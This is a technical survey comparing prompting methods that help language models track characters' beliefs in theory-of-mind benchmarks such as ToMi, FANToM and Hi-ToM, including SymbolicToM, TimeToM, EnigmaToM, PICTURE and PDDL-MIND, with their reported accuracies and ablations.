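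| Model | First-order false belief | First-order true belief | Second-order false belief | Second-order true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% → 94% | 83% → 98% | 64% → 89% | 36% → 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% → 95% | 76% → 97% | 9% → 87% | 2% → 99% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 18% → 80% | 97% → 98% | 56% → 78% | 68% → 98% |
| LLaMA 13B | 67% → 86% | 60% → 82% | 77% → 62% | 53% → 70% |

True-belief accuracy rose for all nine models, a better result than Jung and colleagues got with their filters. Merely hinting that something is hidden from the character would not raise true-belief accuracy. GPT-3.5's second-order baselines are probably too low to be good evidence about its reasoning. Sclar and colleagues found that, on related stories, the model often responded that the text did not contain the information instead of answering.

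Some of the losses came from cutting too much of the story. After collecting the sentences for a graph, SymbolicToM normally keeps only those that involve something named in the question. Without this filter, GPT-4 scored 100% instead of 94% on first-order false-belief questions, and LLaMA 13B scored 96% instead of 62% on second-order ones. Flan-T5-XXL's accuracy on reality questions fell from 63% to 13% with the full method, partly because the model tended to answer with the room when the shortened story mentioned only one container.

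The best evidence for explicit updating comes from stories with a new structure. Sclar and colleagues wrote three sets of stories, with two consecutive false-belief episodes, three active characters, or four containers. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on ToMi scored 98.5% on ordinary ToMi questions but only 51%, 68% and 32% on the new sets. GPT-4 scored 58%, 62% and 97% alone, and 100% on all three with SymbolicToM. The fine-tuned model had evidently learned ToMi's templates, whereas SymbolicToM's update rule still worked when the same kinds of sentence came in a different order.

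SymbolicToM can also require a lot of computation. For five characters and beliefs up to the fourth order, it may need 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 = 205 belief graphs. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* describes an imitation that requires much less, using two prompts in which the model writes its own belief tracker and then answers from it. This imitation did better than the adapted SimToM with some models and worse with others. It also loses the original's distinctive feature, because the model has to apply the rule by itself.

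### TimeToM: when were both characters present?

*TimeToM* prompts the language model to number the events in the story and list the ones each character is aware of. The prompt gives almost the same rules about rooms as SimToM's. For a first-order question, the model then deletes the lines about people entering and leaving and answers from what remains.

Second-order questions get an additional step. The original Mia story has four events, t1 to t4. Noah is aware of all of them, and Mia is aware of t1 to t3. A "belief solver" takes the events both characters are aware of, t1 to t3, and uses them to turn "Where does Noah think Mia thinks the key is?" into "Where does Mia think the key is?" The answer is "drawer". The model has already given its own answer, so it receives the solver's answer as feedback and answers again.

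This shared list is the shortcut that fails when Mia is at the window. If her list correctly includes the move, both lists include it, and the solver answers "jar". The model could still reject the feedback, but the solver provides no reason to do so.

The TimeToM experiments used the same ToMi questions as the original SimToM experiment. With TimeToM, GPT-4 scored 98.75% on false-belief questions, 11 points more than with SimToM, and 90.75% on true-belief questions, 9 points more. GPT-4 had the same true-belief score with no special prompt, so TimeToM avoided the drop that SimToM caused but did not improve on the baseline. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained only one point over SimToM on false-belief questions but 19 points on true-belief questions, where it reached 70%.

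The belief solver accounts for most of the second-order gain. GPT-4 scored 79% on second-order questions when it answered from the character's timeline, 96% when it answered from the solver's events, and 95% when it got the solver's answer as feedback. SimToM had scored 75.75%, so the timeline added about 3 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 65%, 69% and 72% in the same conditions, so it did better with feedback than with the solver's events. Its timelines contained more errors than GPT-4's, and it could sometimes combine its own answer with the solver's to get a better one.

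TimeToM also helped on FANToM. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 got 8.7% without reasoning, 10.4% with chain of thought and 41.7% with TimeToM. Even with TimeToM, the model was wrong about some part of most pieces of information.

### Discrete world models: the model describes each state

Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, leave the whole belief update to the language model. They split a story into one to five chunks. After each chunk, the model writes a short description of what each character knows about the environment and about the other characters. It then answers the question with the story and all its descriptions in its context.

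In the Mia story, a sensible split would end the first chunk after "Mia leaves", so the model would write down who is in the kitchen before it reads about the move. The model may still not apply the update rule, and the move stays in its input even if it does. The method depends on the model writing a correct description and then using it.

In one ToMi story, Isabella moves pajamas to a drawer while Benjamin is in the room, and Benjamin leaves afterwards. With chain of thought, GPT-4 wrote that Benjamin was away during the move, and it answered with the old location. With the descriptions, it recorded that he knew about the move and answered correctly. This was a true-belief question, so assuming that anyone who leaves is ignorant of the move would have led to the wrong answer.

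The gains varied by benchmark. On FANToM, Huang and colleagues report scores of 57.9% with the descriptions and 40.3% with chain of thought. The scores were 83.6% and 70.9% on Adv-CSFB, a set of altered false-belief stories, and 61.8% and 55.2% on the logic puzzles of MindGames. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not improve on ToMi, although the open model Mixtral 8x7B did. These comparisons somewhat favour the new method because they use the number of chunks that worked best on each benchmark.

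Huang and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much tracking a question requires. They count the changes to what the question asks about, then add 5% to 20% of the number of changes to everything else. They labelled 50 problems from each benchmark by hand. ToMi questions involved an average of 2.6 relevant changes and 4.3 irrelevant ones, while FANToM questions involved 2.4 and 59.4. On this account, FANToM is hard mainly because models must find the few relevant changes among many irrelevant ones. Models made more errors on benchmarks that scored higher on the measure, but with only five benchmarks, the correlation could have other causes.

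When Huang and colleagues let a model choose where to split the text, it split at every sentence. Its descriptions became noisier and less accurate, even though the update rule literally calls for a description after every sentence. Wu and colleagues' prompt also goes sentence by sentence, but it asks for much less each time. The model updates only the belief chain in the question, with lines such as "Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is in [green_bucket]".

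### EnigmaToM: a trained store of entity states

*EnigmaToM* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to track the state of the world. A language model first picks out the people and objects that matter to the question, along with attributes such as location. A second model then outputs how each of these changes with every event. This second model is either a Llama model fine-tuned on 25,600 changes that people annotated in how-to articles, or an ordinary language model with a prompt.

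The system uses the characters' locations to record where each event happened and which events each character could observe, then removes the events the relevant character could not observe. It adds the other states to the remaining events as extra text. For nested beliefs, it removes the events each character in the chain missed, one character at a time, and asks a first-order question about what is left.

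This takes far fewer graphs than SymbolicToM. Five characters need five graphs plus one for the real world, however deep the question goes. But with one record per character, B(Noah, Mia) and B(Mia, Noah) both depend on the events that remain after removing what either of them missed. The order of removal makes no difference, so the window version again gets one of the two wrong. Decompose-ToM avoids this by working out what Mia perceives from Noah's version of the story.

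With the prompted version, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 84.7% on ToMi and from 52.1% to 73.3% on Hi-ToM. The trained version was better on FANToM, where it raised GPT-4o from 47.6% to 55.3%. Xu and colleagues then separated the two uses of the entity states. These are the results on Hi-ToM:

| Model | Plain question | States added | Unseen events removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 44.2% | 75.1% | 73.3% |
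| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.4% | 46.0% | 72.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45.6% | 42.3% | 63.2% | 60.5% |

Adding states without removing anything made every model do worse than asking the question alone. The gain appeared only when unseen events were removed, and adding states as well reduced it by 2 to 3 points. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that models fail Hi-ToM because they lose track of the objects. It is weaker evidence about the effect of writing out beliefs, because the added text described objects and their surroundings, not what anyone believed about them. Removal may also not explain the whole gain, since it was paired with an easier, first-order question.

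Xu and colleagues reran TimeToM and discrete world models on seven models, and both methods looked much weaker than in their original experiments. On ToMi, each method did worse than the plain question with six of the seven models. On Hi-ToM, discrete world models beat the plain question with six models and TimeToM with three. TimeToM raised GPT-4o's Hi-ToM score from 52.1% to 63.3% but lowered Gemma 2 27B's from 52.7% to 30.2%. Xu and colleagues had to rebuild TimeToM from its published prompts because its code wasn't public at the time, which may explain some of the shortfall. They were also comparing both methods with their own. Still, a method that works only with certain models or one implementation is not a dependable way to improve belief tracking.

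### ThoughtTracing: weighing several possible beliefs

The other methods settle on one belief state at a time, which is difficult if the story doesn't say whether Mia was looking through the window when Noah moved the key. ThoughtTracing, from Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper, keeps several hypotheses about a character's mind and changes their weights as the character acts. It adapts sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical technique that updates a set of weighted guesses as evidence comes in.

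The language model first writes several hypotheses in ordinary sentences, all with equal weight. At each step, it rewrites each hypothesis to include what the character has since perceived and done. It then estimates how likely the character's latest action would be under each hypothesis, and the hypotheses that make the action more likely gain weight. Finally, it writes a summary that reflects the weights.

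Suppose a story doesn't say whether Mia saw the move, and the hypotheses that she saw it and that she missed it each start with a weight of 0.5. Mia returns and walks straight to the jar. If the model puts the probability of this at 80% under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second, the weight of the first rises to 0.4 / 0.45 = 0.89 and the weight of the second falls to 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.11.

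The method therefore suits benchmarks such as MMToM-QA, where a model has to infer beliefs from people's actions. It helps less with a standard false-belief story, which usually ends before the character acts. The language model also supplies the probabilities, so it could reintroduce its usual error there. A model that predicts everyone will go where the key really is would give too much weight to the hypothesis that Mia knows where it is.

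### Errors that carry forward

In a running account, a mistake persists until something corrects it. If the model misses Mia's departure, it treats her as a witness to everything that follows, as with Decompose-ToM. A filter that judges each sentence separately could get the departure wrong and still judge the move correctly.

Sclar and colleagues reworded ToMi's sentences so that characters "took off from", "quit" or "bolted from" a room instead of leaving it. SymbolicToM then deleted the wrong edges or failed to add the right ones more often, but it still greatly improved the models' answers to belief questions. GPT-3 reliably stated the result of a reworded sentence, while the smaller Flan-T5 models were poor at this. So part of the difficulty was understanding the sentence rather than tracking beliefs.

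Errors are again more likely with nested beliefs. TimeToM's solver needs both Noah's and Mia's timelines to be right, and EnigmaToM can lose an important event if it wrongly removes that event for any character in the chain. Xu and colleagues also checked a sample of the states their trained model wrote. The 8-billion-parameter version was right about 80.7% of the time on ToMi and 77.3% on FANToM. A larger version was right 86% of the time on ToMi but only 70% on FANToM, where its descriptions were more than three times as long and contained more invented details.

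### Events that need interpretation

The update rule doesn't specify what counts as perceiving an event. In one ToMi story, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. The official answer is that Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. Sclar and colleagues showed 20 people this story with different words filled in. When the object was a hat and the new container a box, 80% gave the official answer. When they were an apple and a pantry, only 20% did.

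A pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, so people reasonably assumed that Ethan would see the apple arrive. They applied the update rule correctly but imagined a different layout. Sclar and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding a sentence after each container's first mention to specify which room it was in. This makes ToMi a fairer test of belief tracking, but it also supplies information that a reader of an ordinary story would have to infer.

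Speech raises a similar problem. If Noah tells Mia that the key is in the jar, she perceives the statement, but whether her belief changes depends on whether she trusts him. Wu and colleagues' Hi-ToM prompt tells the model to assume that a listener believes a speaker who left the room after the listener did, and that a public claim affects only first-order and second-order beliefs. A model can follow these instructions perfectly without accounting for why Mia might doubt Noah.

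### Beliefs from before an update

A tracker can also fail by overwriting earlier beliefs. Suppose Mia comes back, looks in the jar and finds the key. To say where she thought it was before she looked, a model has to recover a belief she no longer holds. SymbolicToM's graphs don't directly provide that belief, because they represent only current beliefs and the system deletes outdated edges. TimeToM's numbered events and the successive descriptions in discrete world models preserve the information needed to recover it.

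Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested how well models recall such earlier beliefs. They had Llama 3 70B play both characters in a conversation, with each character's private thoughts hidden from the other. They planned the turn at which a character would change their mind. In one scenario, Alex wants to book a restaurant for an anniversary dinner and assumes he can book on the same day. At turn 4, he learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The model then has to identify what he believed before, what he believes now, or when his belief changed.

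Six models answered these questions with no special prompt. There were four answer options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Question | Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the character believe before the change? | 27.7% | 12.1% | 40.9% |
| What does the character believe after it? | 63.9% | 57.9% | 71.3% |
| When did the belief change? | 67.5% | 47.2% | 76.1% |

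The models could usually tell that a belief had changed and what it had changed to, but on average they were barely better than chance at saying what it had been. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse than chance, so something must have drawn it towards a wrong option, most likely the new belief, which appears among the options in the restaurant example. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the gap as a recency bias, in which newer information crowds out older information. This resembles the usual false-belief error, where a model names the latest location of the key.

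They also argue that the problem lies in how models represent and retrieve earlier beliefs, not in their size, because it persists in larger models. The results only partly support this. Every model did better on current beliefs than on earlier ones, but the two largest scored about 40% on earlier beliefs, while the two smallest scored 12.1% and 15.6%. None of the six was a frontier model when the paper came out, so it is unclear whether the best current models still have this gap.

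Some questions may also be easier than others because characters often signal a change of mind with phrases such as "Actually" or "I just realized", which could help a model find the right turn without understanding the change. Language models, not people, checked whether the questions were sound, and only 340 of the 5,794 questions were about beliefs before an update. Nguyen and colleagues did not test any tracking prompts. A dated record of each belief ought to help a good deal here, since the model could look up the earlier entry instead of reconstructing the belief.

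## Is it better to remove unknown events or to state that they are unknown?

Before the model answers, most of the methods described so far delete the events a character missed. PICTURE (Jeon and Lee, July 2026) argues against this. It keeps the whole story and has the model write out what the character does and does not know. In the paper's experiments, this usually beat removal, but its lead was small on ToMi, and two of the more elaborate removal systems did better on FANToM.

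### How PICTURE works

Like SimToM, PICTURE uses two prompts. The first contains the story, the question and, for ToMi and FANToM, nearly the same rules about rooms that SimToM uses. It then asks "What events does and does not Mia know about?" and tells the model to think step by step. For the Mia story, the model might write that Mia knows the key is in the drawer, that because she had left she does not know Noah moved it, and that she therefore thinks it is in the drawer.

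The second prompt contains this text and the question but not the original story, and the model picks an answer. By then, though, the model has usually reached its answer with the full story in its context.

### Errors in removal

Jeon and Lee illustrate the problem with a ToMi story in which Liam, Jackson and Owen enter a front yard, where a radish is in a crate. Liam leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The question is whether Liam will look in the crate or the bottle. With SimToM, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept only two sentences, "Liam entered the front yard" and "Liam exited the front yard". It correctly dropped the move to the bottle, but also the sentence that placed the radish in the crate. The second prompt then gave no location for the radish, and the model answered "bottle".

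With PICTURE, the same model went through the six events in order. It wrote that Liam knew the radish was in the crate and did not know about the move, and it answered "crate".

A model using SimToM can't recover from a wrong deletion because it no longer has the original story, whereas a model writing free text can still correct a mistake. In a BigToM story, an assistant replaces a baker's jar of raisins with sultanas, and the baker, Amaury, does not notice. With PICTURE, GPT-3.5-Turbo first wrote that Amaury was aware of the swap, then noted that, according to the story, he had not noticed it, and answered correctly. With SimToM, it kept the swap but deleted the sentence saying that Amaury did not notice, and answered incorrectly.

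Jeon and Lee checked GPT-3.5-Turbo's output by hand for 50 of ToMi's false-belief questions.

| Error | SimToM | PICTURE |
|---|---|---|
| Treated an unknown event as known | 18% | 2% |
| Treated a known event as unknown | 30% | 6% |

Deleting too much was therefore SimToM's more common error. Some of these errors must have been harmless, because SimToM answered 81% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly even though at least 30% of the stories contained such an error.

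### Can a model ignore an event that stays in the text?

If the move to the jar stays in the text, the model must avoid basing its answer on it. Jeon and Lee call this inhibition. They mean only that the model answers correctly even though the event is in its prompt, and they make no claim about what happens inside the model.

Critics of removal argue that it avoids the need for inhibition, and they compare it to cheating on the Stroop test, in which people see a colour word such as "blue" in red ink and have to name the ink colour. Deleting the unseen events is like changing the word to "red" first. This is a reasonable objection to using removal as a test of inhibition, but it doesn't make removal a worse way to get correct answers.

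Jung and colleagues had found that models were bad at ignoring unseen events, even with correct labels showing who perceived each sentence. In a preliminary study, Jeon and Lee took the same labelled ToMi stories and stated in words which events the character had missed. The last sentence of the Mia story, for example, would become "Mia does not know that Noah moves the key to the jar." False-belief accuracy rose substantially, and true-belief accuracy did not fall for any model.

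Jung and colleagues' labels left the model to infer from the absence of Mia's name that she didn't know about an event, whereas Jeon and Lee told the model directly what the character didn't know. Their study is good evidence that a model can ignore an event once it has been told that the character doesn't know about it, but it doesn't show whether the model can work that out by itself.

Other evidence also suggests that the object's real location does not always distract a model. In the experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-4o did better in the conditions that gave it the location than in those that withheld it. GPT-5 showed no bias towards information that it had but the character lacked.

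### How much accuracy did PICTURE add?

Jeon and Lee tested PICTURE on the ToMi and BigToM questions that Wilf and colleagues had used, plus 1,540 belief questions from FANToM. They scored each FANToM question individually instead of using the benchmark's strict scoring. The table shows false-belief accuracy for two of the four models.

| Method | GPT-3.5-Turbo: BigToM | ToMi | FANToM | GPT-4o: BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
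|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 41.1% | 64.6% | 10.8% | 88.6% | 80.2% | 52.5% |
| Chain of thought | 56.1% | 55.3% | 49.1% | 90.2% | 83.3% | 76.8% |
| SimToM | 70.4% | 81.0% | 27.0% | 91.5% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PercepToM | 45.7% | 79.7% | 25.3% | 87.5% | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| PICTURE | 86.0% | 83.5% | 58.1% | 96.5% | 90.5% | 91.5% |

PICTURE scored highest for every model on every benchmark, and it beat the best other method by an average of 7.3 points. But on ToMi it led by only 2.5 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.4 with GPT-4o. The runner-up with GPT-4o, at 89.1%, was plan-and-solve, a general-purpose prompt that has the model make a plan and carry it out, and doesn't mention anyone's perspective.

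On ToMi's true-belief questions, GPT-4o scored 91.1% with PICTURE, 72.2% with SimToM and 70.5% with chain of thought. A mere hint that something is hidden can't explain PICTURE's lead. On the same questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 71.9% with PICTURE and 51% with SimToM. The 71.9% may be too high, because PICTURE's overall score of 77.5% implies about 60% if all ten question types count equally, but that would still be higher than SimToM's score.

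On FANToM, GPT-4o's true-belief accuracy was 79.6% with PICTURE, 89% without reasoning and 92.7% with PercepToM, but PICTURE did better than PercepToM on false-belief questions. If the two question types count equally, both methods average about 86%, so removing unknown events worked as well for this model as stating that they are unknown. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, PICTURE averaged 68% and PercepToM 61%.

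More elaborate removal systems also did well on FANToM. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, EnigmaToM scored 68% over all the questions and Agentic-ToM, which lets the model call separate tools to analyse a character's perspective, scored 75.4%, compared with 65% for PICTURE. But PICTURE is simpler to run, and it beat both by at least 8 points on the false-belief questions of the other two benchmarks. Removal can also work very well on ToMi when a program tracks who witnessed what. Jung and colleagues ran SymbolicToM with GPT-4o and got 97.7% on false-belief questions and 100% on true-belief ones. They suspect that the true-belief score is so high because SymbolicToM rewords questions about beliefs as questions about reality.

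PICTURE's lead was largest on OpenToM's questions about where a character thinks an object is. On the coarser first-order questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 85.4 with PICTURE, 63.3 with plan-and-solve and 62.5 with SimToM. The model reached 85.4 without any rules about rooms in the PICTURE prompt. PICTURE led plan-and-solve by only about 3 points on questions about characters' attitudes, many of which assume that the character saw everything.

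OpenToM stories, like those in BigToM, sometimes state outright what a character doesn't know. In one, Richard "had no knowledge of Andrew's actions", so the model only has to repeat this. ToMi and FANToM are better tests here because the model has to infer who knows what from who was present.

Jeon and Lee also tried three newer open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. PICTURE again had the highest false-belief accuracy on every benchmark, leading by 7 to 10 points on ToMi but only about 2 on FANToM. All three models are small, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

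### Is the output format to blame?

Jeon and Lee attribute many of the errors in removing unknown events to strict output formats. PercepToM requires JSON, a structured data format, and Llama 2 7B failed to produce a valid list for more than 95% of the questions. SimToM allows the model to output only the filtered story, with no explanation.

They cite earlier evidence that formats can harm reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that prescribing a JSON layout lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on school maths problems from 76% to 49.3%. Asking for JSON without prescribing the layout lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. On another task, GPT-3.5-Turbo's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help. Strict formats sometimes improved accuracy on classification tasks.

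Later work suggests that how much a requested format lowers performance depends heavily on the model. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that merely requesting a format lowered six open models' scores by an average of 3.9 points, while three recent closed models lost little or nothing. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), a detailed JSON layout lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard maths problems from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its responses were cut off at the length limit. Equally detailed instructions in prose gave 80.7%, and neither affected Claude Sonnet 4.6.

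These studies also disagree about what causes the loss. Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to asking for a format, but *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that it came mainly from software that forces the output to fit the format. Forcing the format lowered one model's accuracy by 25.3 points, while asking for it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. SimToM and PercepToM only ask for a format, so if the 2026 paper is right, the smaller effect applies to them.

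Jeon and Lee provide more direct evidence by testing two intermediate versions with GPT-3.5-Turbo. In one, the model filtered the story with SimToM and then answered using chain of thought. In the other, it wrote PICTURE's free text, removed everything the character did not know, and answered from what was left. The table shows false-belief accuracy.

| Version | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
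| SimToM | 70.4% | 81.0% | 27.0% |
| SimToM, then chain of thought | 74.2% | 81.5% | 52.8% |
| PICTURE's free text, then removal | 81.2% | 81.9% | 34.6% |
| PICTURE | 86.0% | 83.5% | 58.1% |

On BigToM, letting the model reason freely before removing events closed 11 points of the 16-point gap between SimToM and PICTURE. This supports the idea that SimToM's restrictive output causes filtering errors, though the ban on explanations may matter more than the format itself. On FANToM, letting the model reason after removal closed 26 points of the 31-point gap, so most of PICTURE's advantage there came from thinking before answering. But true-belief accuracy fell from 91.8% with SimToM alone to 69.9% with this added reasoning.

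FANToM's answer options may also make removal less useful. In one conversation, Richard misses a discussion of Elena's biggest challenge as a parent. One option repeats what she said, and the other states that Richard is unaware of it. Deleting the discussion still leaves the wrong answer visible in the options. With PICTURE, the model writes that Richard does not know about the conversation, which is close to the wording of the correct option.

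### Does the phrase just mark what to ignore?

PICTURE's results count against one form of the reformatting explanation, that SimToM helped just because the drawer was the only location left in the text. The gain remained when the jar was kept in the text, so it doesn't require hiding the competing answer.

But stating that Mia doesn't know about the move allows another shortcut. The model can skip every event marked as unknown and name the last location in the remaining text. This works whenever the marks are correct, so any reasoning about who saw what has to happen when the model decides which events to mark.

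At least sometimes, GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to associate leaving with ignorance, whatever the order of events. In one ToMi story, Emma and Alexander are in a lounge, Alexander moves some peas from a crate to a bathtub, and Emma leaves afterwards. With PICTURE, the model wrote that Emma did not know about the move because she had left before it happened. In a sample of 50 wrong answers on ToMi, Jeon and Lee found that 80% contained a mistaken account of the character's perspective. The others left out a necessary step, often another character's point of view.

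The instruction may encourage such errors, since asking what Emma does not know suggests that she missed something. Jeon and Lee found a statement of ignorance in all 50 false-belief responses they checked by hand. They don't report how often the model wrongly says a character is ignorant in true-belief stories.

They did try replacing the instruction about what the character knows, again with GPT-3.5-Turbo on ToMi.

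| Replacement | False-belief accuracy | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six wordings of "What does the character know and not know?" | 82.3–83.5% | 74.1–77.5% |
| "Completely ignore what {character} thinks." | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| "Output the incorrect answer for {character}'s perspective." | 69.5% | 68.2% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 57.8% | 70.7% |

Jeon and Lee conclude that the instruction works by encouraging the model to reason about the character's knowledge. Yet telling the model to ignore what the character thinks raised the false-belief score by 19 points compared with a remark about the weather. That is about three quarters of PICTURE's gain over the same remark. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the model must have done worse on other questions. Merely mentioning the character's thoughts seems to have pushed the model towards the old location. The proper instruction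 did more, because it also raised overall accuracy by 3 to 7 points.

A control with wrong labels would show more directly whether the phrase acts as a marker, but Jeon and Lee did not run one. The simplest version would put "Mia does not know that" before a move she watched, but the results would be hard to interpret because a reader might trust the narrator and assume she was looking away. A cleaner version would add Emma, who is never in the kitchen, and label events with true statements about her, while still asking where Mia thinks the key is.

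| Story | Labelled sentence | Correct answer | Answer if the model skips labelled events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia leaves | Mia does not know that Noah moves the key to the jar. | drawer | drawer |
| Mia stays | Emma does not know that Noah moves the key to the jar. | jar | drawer |
| Mia leaves | Emma does not know that the key is in the drawer. | drawer | jar |

A model could pass this test by skipping only the events labelled with Mia's name, so the test would detect only the crudest use of the phrase. With PICTURE, the model also has to write the labels itself. One could test that step with the version where Mia watches through the window, checking whether the model still writes that she does not know about the move. The ToMi prompt's rules about rooms make this error likely.

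## How much of the gain comes from parsing and bookkeeping?

A model can be wrong about Mia's belief because it misreads a sentence, loses track of who is in the kitchen, or gets both of these right and still draws the wrong conclusion about what she thinks. Yi and colleagues built PDDL-MIND to separate these errors. They split the task into three stages, which are parsing the story into events, tracking the state of the world after each event, and inferring beliefs or goals from that state. A fixed vocabulary of events makes the parsing easier, and an ordinary program does the state tracking for the model. If the model then does much better, most of the difficulty must have been in parsing and state tracking. The oracle filter relies on the same logic, except that people do the filtering.

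Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on current benchmarks mostly because of unreliable parsing and state tracking, rather than weak reasoning about beliefs. Their results largely support this, but the program also tracks who has seen and heard what, so it does some of the perspective-taking itself.

### How PDDL-MIND works

PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) is a formal language from 1998 for describing planning problems to a computer. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, the changes it makes. Yi and colleagues wrote rules for seven actions and used them on MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and FANToM.

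| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| move | The character is in the starting room. | The character is in the new room and has seen the objects visible there. |
| open | The character is in the same place as the container. | The container is open, and the character has seen what is inside. |
| close | The character is in the same place as the container, which is open. | The container is closed. |
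| grab | The character is in the same place as the object and isn't holding it. | The character is holding the object and has seen it. |
| drop | The character is holding the object. | The object is in the place where the character is. |
| tell | none | The character has said something. |
| hear | The character is present. | The character has heard it. |

To answer a question, PDDL-MIND takes four steps:

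1. The language model writes down the starting state, which includes the people, objects and places.
2. The model translates the rest of the story into a list of actions. For example, it turns "strides towards" into "move".
3. The program carries out the actions in order and rejects any whose preconditions do not hold. After each one, it lists where the characters are, which objects they have seen and what they have heard.
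4. The model answers the question from this checked trace.

If the model wrote that Mia took the key after leaving the kitchen, the program would reject the action because she was no longer there, so the mistake would not affect later steps.

The Mia story needs a few changes to fit these rules. Objects count as unseen until a character comes across them, so Mia now opens the drawer before she leaves. She also needs somewhere to go, such as the hallway. The rules have no action for putting an object into a container, so the drawer and the jar have to count as places in the kitchen.

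| Action | Where is the key? | Where is Mia? | Has Mia seen the key? | Has Noah seen the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | drawer | kitchen | no | no |
| Mia opens the drawer | drawer | kitchen | yes | no |
| Mia moves to the hallway | drawer | hallway | yes | no |
| Noah grabs the key | Noah's hand | hallway | yes | yes |
| Noah drops the key in the jar | jar | hallway | yes | yes |

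This trace lists the names of the objects Mia has seen, but not which container they were in. The model still has to infer that she saw the key in the drawer because she had just opened it, and that she missed the move because she was in the hallway. If Mia stays in the kitchen and watches, only her location changes in the trace, because the rules add an object to the list of the character who acts, not to the lists of onlookers. The rules also have no action for watching through a window, so a trace of that version of the story would omit its most important event.

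The model has much less to do in conversations, because the program adds each remark to the lists of the people present. In the FANToM conversation about Linda's dog, the remark about its breed would be on everyone's list except Kailey's, so the model only has to check her list to see that she doesn't know.

### What does each stage add?

Yi and colleagues tested 50 questions of each type, leaving out the examples they had used to design the rules and prompts. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy. In the "parsed events" condition, the model translated the story into actions, but the program did not check those actions or track the states.

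| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Parsed events | Full method | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 61.4% | 77.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| MuMA-ToM | 41.8% | 79.6% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| FANToM | 45.3% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 87.5% |

Parsing alone produced about 60% of the total gain on MMToM-QA, 80% on MuMA-ToM and 85% on FANToM. The checked states added another 5 to 11 points. Yi and colleagues also give a FANToM score of 78.5% for the full method, using a different average.

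These figures overstate how much GPT-4o can gain by parsing a story on its own, because the model was still given the seven actions to translate the story into. Accuracy dropped when it also had to invent the rules. It could not reliably work out what each kind of event changes, such as that opening a cabinet reveals its contents. In the original setup, people had written these rules in advance, using examples from the benchmarks. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may reflect how well the rules fit these benchmarks rather than a general improvement in theory of mind.

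Discrete world models, a prompting method in which the model describes each state in its own words, lowered GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA from 61.4% to 36.0%. Guessing would give 50% on these two-choice questions, so random mistakes in the descriptions can't explain the whole drop. The descriptions may have drawn the model's attention to objects the person had seen and passed over, which are usually the wrong answer when the question is about the person's goal.

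Goal questions also account for most of PDDL-MIND's gain on MMToM-QA. GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 43.5% to 85.7%, while its accuracy on belief questions rose only from 85.3% to 91.0%. So the largest improvement on this benchmark had little to do with false beliefs. A list of what someone has seen is especially useful for goal questions because it shows which objects they passed over.

ThoughtTracing had nearly the opposite effect. When Kim and colleagues combined it with chain of thought, GPT-4o's accuracy on belief questions rose from 82.3% to 93.1%, but its accuracy on goal questions fell from 56.1% to 42.9%. They replaced the names of objects and rooms with letters, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Yi and colleagues. Still, a written account of someone's beliefs does not seem to help with goals the way a checked list of sightings does.

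Claude Sonnet 4.5 had even less to gain on belief questions. On those in MMToM-QA, it scored 93.3% with chain of thought and 92.7% with PDDL-MIND. Its overall score of 69.4% with chain of thought implies it got only about half of the goal questions right. PDDL-MIND raised its overall accuracy on all three benchmarks, so the improvement on MMToM-QA must have come from goal questions. On MuMA-ToM's belief questions, PDDL-MIND and discrete world models both scored above 95%, with discrete world models slightly ahead. On these belief questions, at least, a newer model could track state about as well as the program could.

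The paper's comparison of PDDL-MIND's 80.0% on FANToM with ThoughtTracing's 54.7% is less useful than it looks. Kim and colleagues used strict scoring, whereas PDDL-MIND's score is an average over question types.

### Is recording who saw what just bookkeeping?

In PDDL-MIND, state tracking covers both where things are and who has perceived them. Models are much better at tracking where things are. *To Think or Not To Think* reports that on Hi-ToM, GPT-4o got 97.9% of reality questions right, but only 69.2% of first-order belief questions and 38.3% of fourth-order ones. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 98.8% on reality questions to 19.6% on fourth-order beliefs. These models seldom lose track of where the object is, but the reality questions are not a demanding test of state tracking, because a model can answer them by finding the last move in the story.

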